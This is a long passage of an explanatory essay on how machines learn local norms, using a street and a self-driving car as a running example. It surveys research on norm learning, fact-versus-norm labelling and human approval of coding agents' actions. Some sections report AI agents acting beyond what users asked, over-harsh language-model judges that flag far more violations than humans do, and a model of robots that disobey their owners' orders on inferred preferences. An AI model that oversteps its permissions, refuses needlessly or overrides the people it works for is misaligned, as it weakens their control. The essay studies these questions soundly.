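The newcomer also missed a real duty, giving the rule about paying cleaners a probability of only 0.4 after 300 steps. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed, and the newcomer took these failures as evidence against the rule. People try and fail to meet many of their duties, and Oldenburg and Tan say that a better learner should distinguish failing to comply with a rule from having no rule to comply with.

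In another experiment, agents died and were replaced by newcomers who had not learned any rules. A prohibition on picking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations disappeared even when agents lived for 600. A newcomer could learn the prohibition from everyone, but could learn the cleaner's duty from only one other cleaner. The agents also chose again every ten steps which of the rules they were unsure of to follow, so they sometimes abandoned a duty halfway through, leaving less for others to learn from.

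Norms could even arise from nothing. Three agents without any established norms gradually agreed on a set, just by following rules tentatively and watching each other do the same. Many of the rules they settled on had no function. That was probably because the agents minded breaking any rule they believed in, whatever its merits. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* suggests that this may not be all bad, since its 2019 abstract reports that silly rules make a normative system more robust. (Some common norms do actual harm, which is a matter for a later section.)

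Oldenburg and Tan left sanctions, such as telling someone off, out of the village to study how agents learn what the rules are. They note that engineers can often simply build the motivation to comply into a machine. Their framework could include sanctions, which would give agents both evidence that a norm exists and a reason to follow it.

### Norms as patterns of disapproval

On the Bayesian account, a norm is a hidden rule in people's minds that causes them both to stop at the kerb and to shout at those who don't. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) instead defines norms by sanctions, such as the shouting.

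They define a *convention* as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce mainly because others do, such as saying "hello" when answering the phone. They call a behaviour *normative* when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative, and this pattern extends across a society of strangers rather than a family or a circle of friends. Skilled woodwork can be normative without being conventional, because people praise it but carpenters mostly work that way to make chairs that stand up.

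In this theory, sanctions mainly inform the audience. If a woman in a shop says she is appalled by how a neighbour drives past the school, she has sanctioned him even if he never hears of it, because everyone who heard her has learned something about how drivers ought to behave. Leibo and colleagues call someone sensitive to sanctions if adding the memory of such an episode makes that person less likely to do what was sanctioned.

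In Oldenburg and Tan's village, agents kept to shared rules that nobody enforced. A Bayesian can count these rules as norms, but under the definition of Leibo and colleagues they are at most conventions. On our street, a Bayesian can be 71% sure of the kerb norm from the drivers' behaviour alone. Leibo and colleagues would say there is no norm, however many drivers stop, if nobody would ever object to a driver who didn't.

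This suits a monitor in one respect, since it should flag roughly the conduct that would draw general disapproval. But this also makes a norm depend on people's willingness to speak up. If the people who told Brake they would ask a speeding driver to slow down actually stay silent, it seems wrong to conclude that they have no norm against speeding. Leibo and colleagues could reply that gossip afterwards is also a sanction, and that the monitor should look for it.

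Leibo and colleagues also disagree with Oldenburg and Tan about the form of a norm. Oldenburg and Tan's learner picks from a list of rules written in logic. Leibo and colleagues hold that many norms, such as conversational distance, are *implicit*, meaning that people can't put them into words in any standard way but agree about particular cases. No list of written rules would contain such a norm, but a system could still learn to classify cases.

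The deepest disagreement is about motives. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, the sequel to the 2024 paper, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) argue that people act by predicting what a person like them does in a situation like this, somewhat as a language model completes a text, rather than by maximising a reward. A remembered reproach changes the prediction much as an extra sentence in a prompt would, without acting as a punishment. They don't deny that incentives matter, but they claim that their theory explains the same facts more simply because it doesn't require anyone to decide in advance what people value and by how much.

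It is debatable how simple this is. The theory starts with people who have already absorbed a culture, and the sequel acknowledges that it has less to offer on how they absorbed it, which is the part that matters to an engineer whose system has to learn an unfamiliar group's norms. The claim that newcomers will adopt a population's norms is also a conjecture, and it assumes that they can already recognise a sanction. Psychologists haven't settled the matter either. Westra and Andrews's *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* lists rival accounts based on predicting others, learning from reward, sharing intentions, and special mental equipment for norms.

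### Enforcement out of sight

A learner that treats silence as evidence needs an estimate of how many reproaches it would detect. Suppose the camera records nobody reproaching the four drivers who failed to stop. If it records every reproach, the probability of the kerb norm falls to 38%, as before. But if it records only one in ten, because the rest are mutters, looks and remarks in the corner shop, we should expect silence whether or not the norm exists, and the probability is still 68%. An engineer who overestimates how many reproaches the camera records will conclude that people tolerate behaviour they complain about in private.

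A system can also see a sanction and fail to recognise it. Leibo and colleagues retell a story about the anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with an Inuit community in northern Canada. Her hosts repeatedly warned her against showing emotion in public, but she didn't understand until they used stronger and stronger sanctions. Presumably a log of the early warnings would have looked like ordinary politeness.

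If enforcement deters every violation, the learner has no reproaches to record. Drivers might all stop at the kerb, for example, because the last one who didn't was harshly punished. The learner then has to rely on people's compliance and on how much they give up to comply.

Norms can also change faster than the records do. The 2026 sequel by Leibo and colleagues cites experiments in which a whole group adopted a minority's convention once the minority exceeded about 25% of the group. If something similar happens on the street, a learner that gives last year's footage the same weight as last week's may keep reporting a norm that people have dropped.

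### Duties that rarely arise

An ambulance may come down the street only twice a month, so a month of footage contains very little evidence about what drivers should do when one comes. Suppose a learner initially gives a 5% probability to the rule that drivers should pull over, and that the figures for stopping at the kerb apply here too. Two drivers who pull over raise the probability only to 27%. Seven in a row would have to pull over before it passed 95%, the threshold at which Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer counted a rule as learned.

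A higher prior would help, and it could come from similar streets or from the highway code. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that language models could supply priors over norms, since they are trained on a great many rules and arguments about rules. That would probably work well for ambulances, but less well for norms peculiar to one street. The engineer could also lower the threshold for duties where a mistake could do serious harm, because a car that pulls over needlessly loses only a few seconds, while one that blocks an ambulance may cause a death.

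### Common habits and shared rules

Suppose the engineer applies the kerb figures to the speed limit. Only two of ten drivers keep to 50, so the odds are about 3,200 to 1 against a norm of keeping to 50. Yet in the 39-country survey from the first section, hardly anyone called speeding acceptable. The mistake is assuming that 80% of people comply when a norm exists. If 25% would keep to 50 under the norm and 10% without it, the same ten drivers make the norm slightly more likely than not. Oldenburg and Tan's definition has the same problem. A norm that 80% of people break counts as one only if ε is at least 0.8, and at that level a great many rules that nobody holds would also count.

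The opposite mistake is to treat the habit of driving at 58 as a duty. Compliance alone doesn't show which it is, but people's reactions when someone departs from the pattern can help. If a driver does 50 and nobody minds, 58 is probably just a habit.

The driver behind may well sound his horn at someone doing 50, while a woman on the pavement glares at the cars doing 58. These sanctions push in opposite directions. Under Leibo and colleagues' definition, a behaviour is normative if at least one society-wide convention of sanctioning favours it, so driving at 50 and driving at 58 could both be normative on the same street at the same moment. A system that learns only from horns will learn only drivers' norms. Pedestrians' disapproval is quieter, so finding out what they think may require asking them.

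## Using people's judgements and approvals as evidence

An engineer could show clips from the street camera to the people on the pavement and ask whether each driver did anything wrong. Their answers can distinguish cases that look the same in the recorded data. The four cars at 58 left identical entries in the log, but someone who learns that one driver missed the sign and another was late for work can judge them differently. The engineer can also ask about conduct that rarely happens on the street, without waiting for a passer-by to shout.

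But the answers contain errors too. They depend on how the engineer words the question and describes the event. *Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations* notes that a milder description of a violation can make people judge it less harshly, so residents may be more lenient towards a driver described as "making good time" than one described as "speeding". Residents may also misjudge what they saw, or approve out of habit.

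### Asking about facts and asking about rules

Suppose a school bans short skirts and wants software to enforce the ban. To train it, an engineer could ask people which photographs show a short skirt and count every yes as a violation, or ask them which outfits break the rule. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that people answer these two questions differently, even though the rule depends only on whether the skirt is short.

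The researchers wrote four fictional codes. Each listed three features, any one of which was enough to break the code.

| Dataset | What people judged | Features that break the code |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Photographs of outfits | High skin exposure; text or images on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt |
| Meal | Photographs of school meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
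| Pet | Photographs of dogs for an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive |
| Comment | Posts from internet comment boards | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language |

Each dataset had 2,000 items, and 20 online workers labelled each item in each condition. In the *descriptive* condition, the workers never saw the code and only answered whether each of the three features was present. The researchers recorded a violation if a worker reported at least one. In the *normative* condition, the workers read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Nobody took part in both conditions for the same dataset.

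The descriptive condition produced more violations in all four datasets. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for Clothing and Comment, and between 15 and 20 points for Meal and Pet. The two conditions differed significantly on 3.5% of individual comments and 37.8% of individual meals, and on 63% of meals where the descriptive labellers disagreed.

To test whether the gap arose because the normative labellers knew more about the setting, the researchers told a third group what the judgement was for, such as whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting", but didn't show them the code. A significant gap remained. Asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference, and neither did asking for the facts before the verdict.

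Part of the gap could come from combining three answers into one. A labeller who wrongly reports each feature 5% of the time will produce a false violation on 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of harmless items, compared with 5% for a single question. But this can't be the whole explanation, because labellers also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often in the descriptive condition.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm somebody, whereas a wrong factual answer only misdescribes the world. Balagopalan says in MIT IMES's *Study*, a news account of the research, that the team didn't explicitly test the cause. The explanation also fits the dress code better than the school meals, which showed one of the largest gaps even though rejecting a plate of chips harms hardly anyone.

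### How factual labels make a monitor harsher

The researchers then trained standard image and text classifiers on one kind of label or the other, and tested them against normative labels for new items. The classifiers trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and more often predicted violations where there were none. The loss of accuracy was as large as that from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data. On the comments, a larger model trained on descriptive labels was 2.1% more accurate than a smaller one, but training the smaller one on normative labels improved its accuracy by 5.5%.

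Suppose 11 of 20 people call a borderline skirt short, but only 9 of 20 say that the outfit breaks the dress code. If the software follows the majority, the outfit counts as a violation under the first set of answers but not under the second. A classifier trained on the first set learns to flag skirts like this one. Even if it recognises short skirts accurately, it may report pupils whom most people would have let off.

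The effect was measurable partly because the features left room for judgement, such as how big a dog has to be to count as large. The same could apply to "driving too close" or "too fast for the conditions". It applies less clearly to a log of measured speeds, since nobody disputes that 58 is more than 50. But an engineer can take the same shortcut with the log by marking every entry above 50 as a violation. A monitor trained on those labels will flag the woman keeping pace with the traffic, whom the people watching would excuse. To avoid this, the engineer needs those people's verdicts on a sample of the entries.

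The size of the gap may differ with other labellers or items. All the labellers came from one online platform, and the researchers chose items in which at least one forbidden feature could arguably be present. A random sample of items would contain more clear cases, so the average gap would probably be smaller.

No direct replication seems to have appeared, but several studies have examined such judgements in language models. *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (2024) tested GPT-4, Gemini and Claude on home-security videos. All three sometimes recommended calling the police after stating that no crime had occurred. Factual and normative answers can therefore differ in language models too, though here the normative answer was the harsher one. More encouragingly, *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that both the text of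 a rule and its purpose affect models' judgements, as they do people's.

Two studies found that some models judge more harshly than people. In *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), open-source models overestimated how wrong people would find a situation, while most closed-source models came close to the human ratings. In *PROBE* (2026), a language model judged whether AI agents had broken their policies. It flagged violations in 77% of 207 cases, compared with 20% for human reviewers, who disagreed about only one case. It raised 121 false alarms and missed only 4 violations. Neither study compared factual and normative wording, so their models' harshness may have a different cause. But an engineer who replaces human labellers with a language model could end up with a harsh monitor even after asking the right question.

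### When judges misperceive what they judge

People can also answer the right question but be wrong about what happened. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but on video it looked like a grasp, so they approved. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose treating such approval as a judgement of what the person believed they saw. Given that the person believed the hand was holding the ball, the system can infer that they want the hand to grasp it.

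In their model, a person's values assign a reward Rᵢ to each feature i of an event, such as a driver passing too close to a cyclist. If λᵢ is how strongly the feature is really present and εᵢ is how strongly the judge believes it is present, then

true value = Σ λᵢRᵢ

judge's rating = Σ εᵢRᵢ

Suppose a judge rates three clips for two features, whether the driver keeps the traffic moving and whether he passes a cyclist too closely. The judge values the first at 2 and the second at −5. The system is given λ, ε and the ratings, and has to infer these true values.

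| Clip | What happened | What the judge believed | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Kept moving | Kept moving | 2 |
| B | Kept moving, passed too close | Kept moving | 2 |
| C | Kept moving | Kept moving, passed too close | −3 |

The camera angle hid the close pass in clip B and made a safe pass look close in clip C. If a system assumes the judge saw what happened, it has to treat A and C as the same conduct with different ratings. Its best fit is the average of the two ratings, which gives keeping the traffic moving a value of −0.5. To explain clip B's rating of 2, it then has to give passing too close a value of +2.5, so it infers that the judge likes close passes.

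A system that knows the judge's beliefs gets the right answer. Clip A shows that keeping the traffic moving is worth 2. Clip C shows that doing so while passing too close is worth −3, so the close pass must be worth −5. The system can correct the value of clip B from 2 to −3, although the judge noticed nothing wrong with it.

Without clip C, the system could not have worked out a value for close passes, because the judge would never have believed they saw one. In general, two sets of rewards are indistinguishable if they predict the same rating for everything the judge believes they saw. This matters only if the two sets give different values to something that can really happen. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the judge's beliefs are varied enough that every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations the judge has believed they saw. This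 holds even if those beliefs are false.

The system does need to know what the judge believes. The rating of 2 for clip B would also fit a judge who saw the close pass and didn't mind it, and we can't tell from the rating alone which explanation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann raised the same problem about behaviour. A model of the judge's beliefs therefore needs support from outside the ratings.

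Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody can specify exactly what people believe, or even list the features they think in. They show that a broader model can replace the true one if it can represent all the values and ratings that the true model allows, and still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they haven't tested this preliminary proposal. For the street, it would be simpler to ask the judges how much room they think the driver left, or to show them a second camera angle.

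### Approval by habit

Some systems collect approvals in ordinary use. An AI agent that writes software may ask permission before it runs a command, and an engineer could treat each approval as a judgement that the action was acceptable. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents.

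We can measure the evidence in an approval by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of approval if the action is acceptable divided by the probability if it isn't. If someone approves everything, the ratio is 1, so their approval isn't evidence that an action is acceptable. To estimate the ratio for real users, we need to know how often they approve things they shouldn't. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers stopped it, and the other 86.4% approved it. If people approve 97% of acceptable actions, the ratio is 0.97/0.864, or about 1.12.

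Suppose 90% of an agent's actions are acceptable. An approval with this ratio raises the probability that a particular action is acceptable from 90% to only 91%. If a more careful reviewer approved 97% of acceptable actions but only 20% of unacceptable ones, the ratio would be 4.85 and an approval would raise the probability to 98%.

The ratio of 1.12 is rough because it combines figures from ordinary users and paid testers. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing permission requests with an automated check. But even if people approved every acceptable action, the testers' approval rate for the dangerous command would keep the ratio below 1.16.

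Longer sessions made approvals even less informative. The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, which lowers the ratio from about 1.17 to 1.02. Refusals are more informative. Overall, people are 13.6/3, or about 4.5, times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as an acceptable one, so a refusal would raise the probability that something is wrong from 10% to about 33%.

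More approvals don't help much if they come from the same habit. Ten independent approvals, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.12, would combine to a ratio of about 3, but ten approvals from a user who clicks without reading aren't independent. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. They add that a user who refuses a request may be rejecting one action or the agent's whole approach, so even a refusal needs a follow-up question.

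Fatigue is probably not the only reason people approve excessive actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another first set rules to allow, forbid or ask about each kind of action, which cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. Yet the second group blocked a smaller share of the excessive actions, by about 20 percentage points. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved most of the excessive actions when asked. Some may have been happy for the agent to do more than they requested, so we can't count all of these approvals as mistakes.

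Users may also not understand what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the agent's request for approval was uninformative. For example, a request may show a short, routine-looking command that runs a script, but not what the script will do. The user then judges the effects they imagine, like the judge who missed the close pass.

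### When judges disagree

Disagreement among judges can mean that some of them are wrong. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) compared professional reviewers' decisions about online content with labels settled by experts. On a measure that combines missed violations and false alarms, a majority vote of three reviewers scored 3.4 points higher than a single reviewer in one policy area and 2.7 points higher in another, because voting cancelled some individual mistakes. However, these reviewers were applying a written policy, and the experts could say what it meant.

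Our street may have no single norm for experts to interpret. Suppose 80% of drivers accept 58 on a dry afternoon, but only 20% of pedestrians do. In a panel of 15 drivers and 5 pedestrians, we would expect 13 of the 20 to accept it. With 5 drivers and 15 pedestrians, we would expect only 7. The majority verdict reverses although nobody has made a mistake or changed their mind, so the engineer's choice of panel effectively determines the norm.

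Differences between groups can be modest. In *Genes, culture, and neural sensitivity to norm violations*, Japanese participants rated extreme violations at 3.50 on average, and European Americans rated them at 3.17. Both groups rated moderate violations lower. The Japanese participants did not rate normal behaviour as more of a violation than the European Americans did, which suggests they weren't just giving higher numbers to everything.

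Differences can also be hard to find. *Who and What?* (2026) analysed people's ratings of offensive language. In one dataset, most of the effects came from the wording of the text, and no characteristic of the raters had a reliable effect on its own. But age and politics mattered in combination, because older people gave lower ratings than younger ones among strong conservatives and higher ratings among strong liberals. An engineer who compared raters only by age could easily miss this.

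Repeating a question and supplying missing facts help to separate error from a difference in norms. If a judge condemns a clip on Monday and accepts it a month later, at least one answer was probably careless, or the case is very close. If two judges agree once they learn that the driver was taking a child to hospital, they differed about the facts. A disagreement that remains after both checks and follows a division between groups is more likely to reflect different norms. Consistent answers alone don't prove this, because people also have stable habits of answering. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) describes an annotator who avoids strong statements and sticks to literal meanings.

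### A procedure for asking

For each clip, the engineer could ask every judge the following questions.

| Question | What the answer is for |
|---|---|
| What happened, in plain words? | Shows what the judge believes they saw |
| Did the driver break the norms of this street? (yes, no, can't tell) | Gives the verdict a monitor should learn |
| Do you object to it yourself? How strongly? | Separates the judge's own view from their idea of the local norm |
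| Why? | Shows whether the judge considered the circumstances |
| What else would you need to know to change your answer? | Finds possible exceptions |

The first and last questions follow *NoRA* (2026), which had people describe first-person videos. They listed observable facts without words such as "rude" or "irresponsible", and noted missing facts that could change the decision. Asking factual questions first can influence the verdict. Balagopalan and colleagues found no significant effect of order with their simple codes, but cite a classic study in which jurors were less likely to convict if they first estimated the probability that the defendant had committed the act. The engineer could ask half the judges for the verdict first and compare the two groups' verdicts.

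The judges should come from every group whose norms matter on the street, including pedestrians and drivers, and the engineer should keep each group's answers separate. *VideoNorms* (2025) used annotators' country of residence, languages and descriptions of themselves to check that they belonged to the culture they were judging, and trained them on 20 examples before they started annotating. Training people to judge speeds on the street should likewise explain the questions, but without hinting at which speeds are acceptable.

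All the judges should see the same context, such as the weather, the traffic and the time of day. If the monitor won't know about an injured child in the car, the engineer should collect one verdict without this fact and another with it. The first shows how the conduct looks from outside, and the second shows when a person should be able to override the monitor's alarm.

The engineer can test how far to trust a judge's approvals by including a few clips that nearly everyone would condemn, such as a car passing the school gate at 90. If someone approves these too, the engineer should give their other approvals little weight. *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (2023) also had a second person check each judge's reason, and dropped judgements whose reasons made no sense. This removes careless answers but keeps unpopular ones that have sensible reasons. For example, it would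 drop someone's approval of reading at the wheel if their reason was that reading is always great.

The record should include how many judges gave each answer and how many couldn't tell. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) accepts an item only if at least two-thirds of the annotators choose the intended better option and the intended class of standard (such as moral or non-moral), and fewer than half call it unclear. Every rejected item failed on the class of standard, so people may agree that one act is worse than another but disagree about whether the worse act is immoral. This filter is useful for building a set of clear examples, but a monitor also needs the disputed cases because they show where the boundary is uncertain.

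The number of judges matters as well. If 13 of 20 randomly chosen residents accept a clip, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of all residents who would accept it runs from 41% to 85%. If 2 of 3 accept it, the interval runs from 9% to 99%. Both are majorities of about two-thirds, but an engineer who stores only "acceptable" can't tell which result is less certain or which clips to show to more people.

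## Choosing the standard: human-level or better than typical

With enough good data, a car could learn both what drivers do on our street and what people there approve of. Somebody then has to decide which of these, if either, it should aim for.

### Four targets for one street

The car could drive as people typically do, or as a competent and careful person would, meaning someone who is trained, awake and watching the road but still has human limits. It could also keep to the norm that people endorse but often fail to meet, or follow a better norm than people there now hold. The table uses invented speeds to show what each target might mean.

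| Target | Dry afternoon | When the school lets out | What the engineer has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical conduct | 58 | 48 | What drivers do |
| Competent and careful person | About 52 | About 35 | What good drivers do, and who counts as good |
| Endorsed norm | At most 55 | At most 40 | What people accept once they know the facts |
| Better norm | At most 40 | At most 20 | What people ought to accept |

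The choice matters even more for a monitor. If it compares drivers with a careful person, it will not flag the man who missed the sign behind the van, because a careful person would have missed it too. If it applies the endorsed norm, it will record a breach and leave someone else to decide whether it was excusable. If it goes by typical conduct, it will also pass the man who is speeding because he is late for work. Most drivers go as fast as he does, so a monitor that applied the endorsed norm would flag nearly every car on the street.

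Meeting the human-level standard differs from copying typical conduct. A car that meets the standard tries to stay under 55, though it fails on most trips on this street, while a car that copies typical conduct drives at 58 because other drivers do. Only the approach in the last row of the table replaces the norm.

### Reasons to stay close to what people do

Other people have to predict what an automated car will do. A driver who has used the street for years may expect the car ahead to go through a light that has just turned amber. If the automated car brakes hard instead, it follows the safer rule, but the driver behind may hit it.

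For some norms, the right thing to do is whatever other people do. Olson (2022) argues in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* that conventions cannot be judged against a first principle, but that some gain moral weight because people need to coordinate. His example is driving on the right. Even if a self-driving car calculated that the left was slightly safer, it would be dangerous for it to switch sides alone.

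Legitimacy is also a concern, because the residents never agreed to let a software company improve their street. Many people dislike the idea of machines making such choices at all. The first six of the nine studies in Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* found an aversion to machines making morally relevant decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because people think machines lack a complete mind. Picking a speed may not seem like a moral decision to most people, but deciding that the whole street's norm is wrong probably would.

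Finally, the system may have inferred the wrong ideal. A car that copies drivers imperfectly still stays close to ordinary driving, whose results are known. If it pursues an inferred ideal instead, nothing keeps it close to familiar behaviour, as with the video-game program that kept luring its enemy off the edge of the board.

### Reasons to do better

People don't endorse most of their mistakes. The woman who was thinking about dinner while driving would rather have noticed her speed, and nobody on the street benefits if a self-driving car copies her lapse.

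A machine's mistakes also follow a different pattern from people's. Suppose 1,000 drivers pass the bend by the school each day, and each misjudges it on 1% of trips, independently of the others, so about ten get it wrong on a typical day. Suppose instead that 1,000 cars run the same software, which misjudges the bend only in a certain low sunlight that occurs on 1% of days. The average failure rate is the same, but on three or four days a year every car gets the bend wrong. The standard "as good as a typical person" misses this difference, so a standard for a fleet should limit failures that happen together as well as the average failure rate. On the other hand, one update can fix all 1,000 cars, which isn't possible with drivers.

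Some human excuses also don't apply to machines. We forgive a driver a moment's inattention because nobody can concentrate all the time, but a self-driving car doesn't daydream or rush because it's late for work. This argument applies better to slips and temptation than to false beliefs, since a parked van can hide a sign from a camera as easily as from a person.

### Whether people hold machines to the same norms

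The argument about excuses assumes that people would judge a machine more strictly, or at least differently. Psychologists have mostly tested this with life-and-death dilemmas. In the trolley problem, someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. Scheutz and Malle describe a version that Malle and colleagues designed in 2015 to compare judgements of humans and robots directly. According to *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022), participants expected a robot, more than a human, to sacrifice one person to save four, and they judged a human less severely than a robot for not diverting the trolley.

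The same paper describes a later set of more than 80 randomised experiments, which concluded that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. If this holds on our street, people would see much less difference between a slip, a false belief and a deliberate violation by a car than by a human driver. They would ask how fast the car was going and whether anyone got hurt.

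However, *AI in the Sky* found that in a dilemma about a lethal missile strike, more than 80% of participants said the agent should launch the missile. They applied this norm equally to a human drone pilot and two artificial agents, but they blamed the pilot and the machines differently. The paper attributes this difference to people less readily seeing a machine as part of a social structure that could justify its decision, as a chain of command might justify a pilot's.

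*Innocence over utilitarianism* studied dilemmas in which doing nothing was not an option. Across eight experiments, 3,752 participants judged a robot's or a human's choice of whom to rescue after an accident. They thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent victim than of one that rescued two people who had caused the accident, and a web survey of about 19,000 people showed the same pattern. So people who expect a machine to save the greater number in one dilemma may not want it to in another.

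These dilemmas are very different from driving at 58 on a dry afternoon, and no single rule such as "machines should be stricter" follows from them. But they suggest that people's verdicts on human drivers may not carry over to automated cars. An engineer could test this by telling half the judges that the car in a clip has no driver.

Scheutz and Malle want to use such findings to set functional, moral and legal requirements for robots, so that people find the robots' actions as acceptable as possible. This is a sensible way to learn what people expect of machines, but it can't show that those expectations are good.

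### Learning a norm that nobody follows perfectly

To aim for the endorsed norm, the car has to learn it from people who often fall short of it. Demski proposes this as a research goal in *Learning Normativity*. People's behaviour reveals a lot about a norm, but they sometimes break it. Their approval is also informative, but he would not treat it as accurate enough to check everything else against. The rules they can state usually hold, but not always, and even teachers and dictionaries are sometimes wrong.

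Yet children learn to speak well from this sort of evidence. They hear slips of the tongue and mostly learn not to copy them, although no one can give them a complete set of rules. Some end up speaking better than their teachers. Demski concludes that a machine could also learn to follow a norm better than the people it learned from, and that we could tell if it did. He doubts that pure imitation would be enough. The chess models described earlier show that imitation can remove scattered mistakes, but it can't remove one that most people share.

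His follow-up, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, adds that people have systematic biases, so a system must be able to reinterpret what they have already told it. For example, it might learn that residents are lenient about clips filmed from the driver's seat, and then discount all their earlier judgements of such clips. He also wants people to be able to criticise how a system reaches its answers. They could then object to a car that slows to 40 outside the school only when it detects a speed camera, even though 40 is the right speed.

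In a review of the agenda, Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman object that language has no single ideal. Newspapers differ in how they treat facts, and what a reader will believe in a novel depends on the genre and the reader. People who prescribe correct usage usually have a social or political aim. The reviewers accept that a machine might be superhuman at grammar, but argue that "superhuman at language" could only mean outperforming people at many tasks, each with its own norms.

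Philosophers would also dispute the example because they disagree about whether meaning is normative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) traces the view that language is conventional back to Aristotle, but describes a continuing debate about whether meaning is normative in any wider sense. Demski doesn't need to settle this debate, because he needs only cases that speakers themselves would call mistakes, and there are plenty. Typing "recieve" is a mistake in both a contract and a novel, but a sentence without a verb, which is a fault in a contract, may work well in a novel.

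Driving involves both kinds of case. Failing to see a child at the kerb is like a misspelling, because drivers and pedestrians alike would call it a mistake, and a car that never did it would be better by everyone's standards. Whether 55 is too fast is like a question of style, because the answer depends on the hour and on who is judging. Driving is harder than writing in one respect, because a writer can use different styles for a newspaper and a novel, while drivers and pedestrians have to live with the same speed from a car at any given moment.

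The agenda also leaves a problem open for any system that may reinterpret all its feedback. Something has to guide the reinterpretation, and that guide may also be wrong. Demski hopes one learner can handle every level at once, including feedback about itself. Jérémy and his colleagues reply that the result would depend heavily on the learner's starting assumptions, and that different learners might reach different conclusions. Demski's first attempt at a formal system did not achieve full reinterpretation. The language example makes it plausible that machines can learn the endorsed norm, but nobody has yet turned it into a method with guarantees.

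### When to overrule the person in charge

A car that has learned its owner's preferences may infer that her latest instruction is a mistake. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) work out when a robot should act on such an inference. In their model, a person gives orders that the robot may or may not follow, and both aim to satisfy the person's preferences. Only the person knows those preferences, but she sometimes gives the wrong order.

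Suppose the owner asks for the speed she prefers on 80% of trips and the other speed on the rest, and the car begins with even odds on whether she prefers 50 or 58. Each order multiplies the odds in favour of the requested speed by 4. If she has asked for 50 on eight trips and for 58 on two, including today's, the odds are 4⁶, or about 4,000 to 1, that she prefers 50. A car that always obeys drives at her preferred speed on 80% of trips, while a car that infers her preference drives at 50 today, against her order, and over many trips will nearly always be right.

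Milli and colleagues prove in general that, if the robot's model is correct, the best inferring robot expects to do at least as well as an obedient one on every round, and that total obedience is the best policy only if the person never errs. In the long run, the inferring robot follows only the orders that are optimal. The worse the person's orders, the more she eventually gains, though the robot learns more slowly from her.

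The result can reverse if the model leaves something out. Perhaps she asked for 58 today because there is an injured child on the back seat. If the car's model doesn't include emergencies, the car treats her order as careless and drives at 50, disobeying her when speed matters most. In simulations with ten relevant features of each action, robots that were missing some features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more and still did better than those that always obeyed. An engineer who is unsure which features matter should therefore include too many rather than too few. Being wrong about how often the person errs was less harmful: it made no difference to a robot that chose the preferences that best explained the person's orders, though it could mislead the theoretically optimal robot.

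The paper also gives a test for missing features. If a robot's model includes the right features, it should nearly always be able to find preferences that make any single order sensible. For example, suppose a car can drive at 30, 50 or 58, and its model assumes that people care only about time saved. If its owner likes saving time, 58 is best, and if she dislikes it, 30 is best. No preference about time makes 50 the best choice, so an order to drive at 50 shows that the model lacks something, such as danger. The robot obeys for an initial period while it counts such orders, and keeps obeying if there are too many. With an initial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and just as well when they weren't.

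The test would not catch the injured child, because a liking for speed also explains an order to do 58. A car would do better to ask before departing from an unusual order. Milli and colleagues advise designers to err on the side of obedience for now. Their model also leaves out pedestrians. It shows when a machine may correct a person for that person's own benefit, so a car that inferred its owner's wishes perfectly would do 70 past the school if she really wanted it to.

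### Norms that are bad

What people endorse can be bad too. In the kerb example, the learner found an exception for drivers with a lorry close behind. Suppose the three drivers nobody reproached had instead each driven past someone from a hostel for asylum seekers. With the same figures, the learner would be just as confident in the rule "stop unless the person comes from the hostel", which would be vile even though people on the street really accepted it.

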